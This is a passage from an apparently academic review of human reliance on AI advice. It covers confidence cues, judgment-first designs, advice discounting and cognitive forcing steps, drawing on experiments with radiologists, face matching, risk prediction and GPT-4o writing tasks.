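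The test conditions were favourable. Participants knew they had to judge each result, had about five minutes to do so and could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. The tests may therefore have missed a benefit of the new interface for people with less time, or a drawback if busy people would stop checking once they saw a column of ticks.

### Cheaper checks that don't find more errors

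An aid can make a check easier without making it more likely to find and fix an error. It can also draw people away from a better check. Suppose that users search the web for 30% of answers and a search catches 60% of errors, so they catch 18% of all errors. A designer then adds a confidence label that takes a second to read. Users now search for only 10% of answers and rely on the label for the rest, and it exposes 10% of the errors in those answers. They catch 6% of all errors by searching and 9% from the label, for a total of 15%, so they miss more errors than before, although checking takes much less work.

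A sign is more useful the more it differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an interface shows a full set of green ticks on 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. A user who sees the ticks should raise their estimate that the answer is right only from 80% to about 82%. If the ticks appeared on just 20% of wrong answers, the estimate should rise to 95%. The ticks are equally quick to read in both cases, and a user who never learns which answers were wrong cannot tell the two interfaces apart.

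Participants doubted Theta's wrong answers more than its right ones when it gave only sources, but not when it gave only an explanation. Kim and colleagues asked them to rate how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. With an explanation alone, the average was 5.5 for both right and wrong answers. With sources alone, it was 4.5 for right answers and 3.9 for wrong ones. The researchers also asked whether participants would want to ask Theta a follow-up question. With an explanation, about 28% did, whether the answer was right or wrong. With sources, 34% did when the answer was right and 47% when it was wrong.

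This difference may also explain why Jain and colleagues' raters did better with the fact-checking tool's evidence alone than when they also saw its verdict. A rater who sees only a quotation has to work out what it implies, while one who also sees the verdict can adopt it even when it is wrong and the quotation conflicts with it.

The more useful aids tended to look different when the answer was wrong. Fluent explanations, shaded words and ticks based on an agent's own account often looked much the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so they mostly reassured people. Evidence didn't have to come from outside the AI to help. The highlighted path in the mazes and Theta's contradictory explanations both came from the AI, and people accepted fewer wrong answers with either.

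An aid also has to reach people who are not looking for errors, and links seldom reached them. The AI users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred short excerpts from a source because these took less effort to check. Kim and colleagues suggest making sources more prominent or placing them above the explanation. A stronger test would repeat their experiment but replace the links with the passage that confirms or contradicts the answer, printed beside it. If people still accepted most wrong answers with the contradicting passage in front of them, the effort of checking could not be the main reason they accept wrong answers.

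## Whether asking for a judgment first improves accuracy, and what it costs users

Designers can also change when an AI's answer appears. In a judgment-first design, users give their own answer before they see the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. After that, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

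### What answering first changes

Asking people for their own answer first keeps the AI's answer from influencing it. In the biodiversity question, someone who half-remembers Colombia has a chance to think of it before a chatbot suggests Venezuela. Answering first also shows people when they disagree with the chatbot. Someone who writes "Colombia" before seeing "Venezuela" knows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but might never have noticed the disagreement if they had seen "Venezuela" first.

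Noticing a disagreement with the AI helps people only if they can tell which answer to keep. Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions. The person is right on 150, the AI is right on 180, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 60 questions, and the AI will be right on 45 of those. On five other questions, both will give the same wrong answer, so no disagreement will alert the person to the error. Always keeping the first answer gives a score of 150, while always switching to the AI's answer gives 180. To beat the AI, the person must keep a larger number of right first answers, out of 15, than wrong ones, out of 45.

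### Why people stick to a first answer

Research on human advice suggests that people will too rarely switch from their own answer to the AI's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, a tendency known as egocentric discounting. *Seeking advice* calls this the most consistent finding about how people use advice.

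Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured the weight directly. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again with their own estimate and another student's, and gave a final one. If *i* is the initial estimate, *a* the advice and *f* the final estimate, the weight of the advice is

*w* = (*f* − *i*) / (*a* − *i*).

A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the student adopted it. The average weight was 0.27, although students earned a bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. In one of Yaniv's examples, a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and receives the advice 1830. With a weight of 0.27, the final estimate would be about 1885. Weighting both estimates equally would give 1867 or 1868, within two years of the true date of 1869.

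Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons behind the advisor's. This fits his finding that students who knew more gave advice less weight. They also gave less weight to advice far from their own estimate. An AI that explains its answer might narrow the gap. But *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that forcing designs still explain only the AI's recommendation, so people who prefer another answer get no help evaluating that answer.

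People may also discount the AI's answer because they have committed to their own. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people find decisions hard to reverse, and that those who do reverse one feel more regret even when the outcome improves. An experiment could separate the effect of commitment from that of having reasons by asking half of the participants to record an answer first and the other half only to think about the question. Both groups should discount the AI's answer about equally if discounting comes from having reasons, but those who recorded an answer should discount it more if it comes from commitment.

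Discounting advice reduces accuracy more when the advisor is better than the person. Yaniv's students received advice from their peers, so equal weighting was a sensible standard. *Context of advice* notes that when the advisor is more accurate, even equal weighting gives the advice too little influence. Consulting more advisors doesn't solve the problem. Yaniv (2012) reports that people who already hold an opinion give other opinions about the same total weight whether they see two, four or eight. Someone who consults several chatbots after forming an opinion may therefore be little more willing to change it than someone who consults one.

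Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisors gain a reputation quickly and lose a good one more easily than they gain it. Asking people for a judgment first could unfairly damage an AI's reputation. In the example with 200 questions, the person is wrong in 45 of the 60 disagreements, but without feedback could mistake many of those errors for the AI's.

In Yaniv's 2004 experiment, everyone gave an estimate before seeing any advice, so it can't show that answering first made them discount the advice. Testing that requires comparing people who answer first with people who see the advice from the start.

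### Comparing the two orders

Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI estimated how likely each finding was and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's estimates together with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 experts had reported it.

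Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same man. Each person judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer on screen, and 40 where they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

Green and Chen studied two prediction tasks in March 2019 for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In one, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a criminal defendant would be arrested or miss a court date before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Some participants worked alone, some saw a statistical model's estimate immediately, and some saw it after making their own. The experiment has no rates of overreliance or underreliance because an estimate such as 40%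 is neither right nor wrong. Green and Chen instead scored each estimate *p* as 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| | AI's answer at once | Judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| **X-rays** | | |
| Wrong AI labels accepted | 38% | 34% |
| Right AI labels rejected | 4% | 6% |
| Final accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| **Faces** | | |
| Final answers that matched the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
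| Right AI answers rejected | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| **Predictions** | | |
| Score for defendants | 0.774 | 0.782 |
| Score for borrowers | 0.802 | 0.813 |

The acceptance and rejection rates for X-rays cover only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree, because the reference diagnoses are most reliable for those findings. The rates for faces are calculated from the published shares of all decisions.

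On X-rays, asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's answer reduced overreliance (accepting wrong AI answers) by four percentage points but raised underreliance (rejecting correct ones) by two. At those rates, asking first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about 6% overall. Asking first did not significantly change final accuracy.

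*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested other changes to AI advice, uses a similar comparison to find out whether a design makes people more discerning or just more likely to agree. If people agree more with everything, they lose about one point of resistance to wrong advice for each extra point of right advice they follow. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises as long as they lose less than three points for each point gained. People in that experiment lost 0.88 points, so the designs mostly changed how often they agreed. The radiologists lost about two points for each point gained when they saw the AI's answer at once instead of judging first. They were therefore less discerning, but the AI was accurate enough that agreeing more often still raised their accuracy.

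The radiologists' results also show how strongly an AI's label can influence people. Findings that the AI rated just below the 60% threshold for a flag had similar evidence to those it rated just above it. Radiologists who saw the AI's estimates at once reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The gap was 28 points in the first group and 15 in the second, so the flag itself seems to have added about 13 points. An unplanned analysis suggests that the flags had less influence when more was at stake, which fits the cost-benefit view. Seeing the flags at once raised the share of flagged findings that radiologists reported from 65% to 76% for non-critical findings, but only from 65% to 67% for critical ones.

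Answering first removed this pull and most of the AI's influence. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Even if every change had been a correction, accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point, so their final accuracy of 90% is close to what they would have scored without the AI, which scored 94%.

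The people matching faces switched much more readily, on 44% of the pairs where the AI disagreed with them. By the published figures, they switched about 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from about 88% on their first answers to 93.2% on their final answers, slightly higher than the AI's accuracy alone. However, they were not significantly more accurate than when they saw the AI's answer at once.

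The interface may explain why the radiologists so rarely changed their answers. They had to reopen a finished list of 33 diagnoses to change one, whereas the face-matching program showed each disagreement separately and prompted users for a second answer. The radiologists' expertise may also have mattered, since Yaniv found that people who know more give less weight to advice.

For faces, asking for a judgment first unexpectedly increased the share of the AI's errors that ended up in people's final answers, from 28% to 38%. Kokje and colleagues attribute this to pairs on which people's first answer matched the AI's wrong one, so they saw no disagreement and had no reason to look again. They report that judgment first does better if those pairs are excluded, but that comparison is unfair because it keeps equally difficult pairs for people who saw the AI's answer at once. Before seeing any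 advice, people made the same mistake as the AI on about 26% of its errors. The other 12 points of the 38% come from people who were right at first and switched to the AI's answer. Each person saw only three AI errors in each condition, so these figures are rough.

This result also shows how much the overreliance rate depends on the definition used. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only switches to the AI's wrong answer after an initial disagreement, which excludes errors that the person and the AI shared from the start. By that definition, overreliance on faces was 16%.

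### A benefit that came before the advice

Only Green and Chen found a significant improvement in final results. In their study, asking people for a judgment first produced the highest average score of any design in both tasks, although the gains were very small.

People's first estimates, made before they saw the model's estimate for that case, already accounted for about 70% of the total gain over working alone in one task and 75% in the other. First estimates about defendants scored 0.772 on average, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw the model. For borrowers, the scores were 0.799 and 0.757. First estimates improved over the 40 cases about defendants, and sharply after the first case about borrowers, so Green and Chen think people learned from the model's earlier estimates. People who saw the model's estimate at once may have learned just as much, but they never made estimates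 alone, so their learning can't be measured.

Asking people for their own judgment first did not make them better at recognising the model's mistakes. They gave its estimate no more weight when it was accurate than when it was inaccurate. But judging first did reduce a racial disparity in how much weight people gave the estimate. When the model's estimate was higher than their own, people who saw it immediately gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Asking for a judgment first cut this gap from 0.38 to 0.07.

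Some participants told Green and Chen that they had tried not to look at the model's estimate until they had reached their own conclusion. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of answering first, because some people in the group that wasn't asked to do so did it voluntarily.

Letting people decide whether to see the AI's answer did not help either. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could press a key to see it, and did so for 26.5% of the pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as with the answer always on screen. They were slightly less accurate when the AI was right, and not significantly more accurate when it was wrong.

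### Forcing with language models

Asking for a judgment first suits questions with short answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay usually wants to avoid writing one, so a step that forces them to think has to come after the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such steps with 214 people and five writing tasks. For each task, the language model GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

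Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, completed a forcing step, rated the work again and wrote feedback. For the forcing step, one group identified an assumption behind part of the plan. Another chose the plan's most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button. The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone's feedback accepted work that contained an error.

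Overreliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that considered what might go wrong. The difference between these two groups, at most about 19 percentage points, was the only significant one. No forcing step differed significantly from the control group in overreliance, underreliance or accuracy. The abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore based on a comparison with another forcing step. The control group also rated the work before and after its button click, which may have prompted some thought.

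The simple tests treated several answers from the same person as independent. A further analysis accounted for this, and its results appear to reverse the main finding. In that analysis, the group that looked for assumptions had 0.45 times the control group's odds of accurate feedback (*p* = 0.002). Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the analysis as consistent with the raw results, in which that group was the most accurate.

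A likely explanation is that the analysis coded accurate feedback as inaccurate. Its results rank all four groups in the opposite order to the raw data, and show more accurate feedback on tasks with planted errors, where the raw data show less. If so, looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of inaccurate feedback, which would be good evidence for forcing with language models. Until the researchers confirm or correct the analysis, the experiment doesn't show whether forcing helped.

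*Who Does What?* (2026) cites an experiment that came closer to asking for a judgment first. The experiment tried to limit the harm from language models' false statements, using designs called "read first", "highlight" and "formulate" that encouraged users to consider their own decision first. The review also cites this work as evidence that forcing can increase automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contradictory information.

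Forcing has also failed outside language models. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among participants low in Need for Cognition. Fok and Weld's argument could explain this, since nobody can confirm a forecast of violence by thinking about it longer.

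Partial explanations force people to think by leaving them part of the problem to solve. *AI Watchdog* describes what is probably the shortest-route experiment mentioned earlier, and reports that complete AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers more than partial ones did. If it is the same experiment, its result is no longer hard to explain on the cost-benefit view, because the most effective version left people the least to work out.

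### Time, effort and dislike

Fogliato and colleagues expected asking for a judgment first to take longer, because people do the task alone and then reconsider it, but radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray whether or not they answered before seeing the AI's estimates. Times varied so much between people that answering first could have added more than a minute per X-ray without the study detecting it. The radiologists who answered first also changed almost nothing after seeing the AI's estimates, so they may have spent little time on them. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier work in which requiring a judgment first improved performance but took more time.

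Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in mental load between their four groups, based on participants' ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and other factors. However, most of the tasks involved reading a draft of several hundred words and an even longer source, which could have made one or two extra questions seem trivial. The same questions might be more noticeable after a two-line answer.

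People's opinions of a forcing design are a poor guide to how well it works. Participants in the writing study found the what-if questions more helpful than the question about assumptions, yet accepted more errors with them. The radiologists who answered first rated the AI as less useful than their colleagues did. They may have disliked the order, or got little use from advice they rarely followed. Buçinca and colleagues reported that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but, as discussed earlier, their data support this only weakly.

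Short paid experiments are weak evidence of whether people would abandon a product. Ghosh and colleagues assigned participants to groups in rotation, so about the same number should have started in each. Sixty people finished in the control group, 59 in the group with both forcing steps, 50 in the group with only the what-if questions, and 45 in the group with only the question about assumptions. Burden probably doesn't explain these differences, because the group with both steps should then have lost the most people. But if the least careful people left the assumptions group, that alone could have made its results look better.

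It is also unclear whether the effect of forcing fades. People's first estimates about defendants improved over 40 cases, so they at least did not stop trying within a single session, but none of these comparisons followed people for weeks. *Who Does What?* connects forcing with "alert fatigue" among physicians, who can become less responsive to warnings when they see too many. As raters gained practice, they also stopped benefiting from the evidence supplied by Jain and colleagues' fact-checking tool. A direct test would use the same forcing step every working day for several months, with planted errors throughout.

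### Waiting only when an answer is doubtful

Even a short forcing step takes a lot of time if people face it all day. Suppose someone receives 200 AI answers a day, of which ten (5%) are wrong. A 30-second wait before each answer takes 100 minutes. If waiting cuts overreliance from 64% to 48%, as forcing did in the meal experiment, the person accepts 1.6 fewer wrong answers a day, or one fewer for about every 62 minutes of waiting.

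Suppose instead that the wait applies only to the 40 answers most likely to be wrong, and that these include six of the ten errors. The waits then take 20 minutes in total and prevent about one accepted error, or roughly 21 minutes per error prevented. If time is worth $30 an hour, the cost of preventing an error falls from about $31 to $10. Under the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, selective waiting could make sense for errors too minor to justify waiting on every answer.

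These rates come from the meal experiment, in which the AI was wrong five times as often, and people who rarely see an error might respond differently. The rates also pool three forcing designs, only one of which made people wait.

The calculation also leaves out right answers that people reject. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about five points when the AI was right. At those rates, waiting on all 200 answers would gain 1.9 right answers and lose 9.5. Waiting on only the 40 doubtful ones would gain 1.1 and lose 1.7. Forcing would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 21% of the answers were wrong, and in this example only 15% of the doubtful ones are.

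Whether selective forcing works therefore depends on the signal that selects the answers. Earlier results show how well three possible signals would do. The first is low confidence in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking tool. The second is a request for a similarity score, which people might make when in doubt. Kokje and colleagues tested this option in an experiment that showed 77 people the AI's answer for each pair of faces and let them request the score. The third is disagreement between the AI and a person's first answer in the face-matching version of judgment first.

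| Signal | Share of answers selected | Share of AI errors selected | Selected answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 20% | 60% | 15% |
| Low confidence of the fact-checking tool | 15% | 47% | 40% |
| Request for a similarity score | 13% | 20% | 12% |
| Disagreement with a person's first answer | 15% | 74% | 36% |

People's requests identified errors only slightly better than chance. The tool's confidence identified them much better. The answers selected by confidence were wrong often enough that, at the rates found in the meal experiment, asking for a judgment first would improve accuracy. But the tool calculated its confidence by checking each sentence 50 times, and an ordinary chatbot may not have such a reliable signal.

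Direct tests of selective forcing are harder to find than proposals for it. In addition to the proposal by Buçinca and colleagues described earlier, *Who Does What?* cites one for "selective frictions" with language models. The face-matching experiment comes closest to a test, because participants were asked for a second decision only after a disagreement. Disagreement was also the signal that caught the most errors.

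However, this signal takes a lot of time to produce, because a person has to answer every question alone. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 200 of them take 100 minutes, as long as waiting every time. That may be acceptable for an officer checking passports, who has to look at every face anyway, but it makes much less sense for someone who asks a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer.
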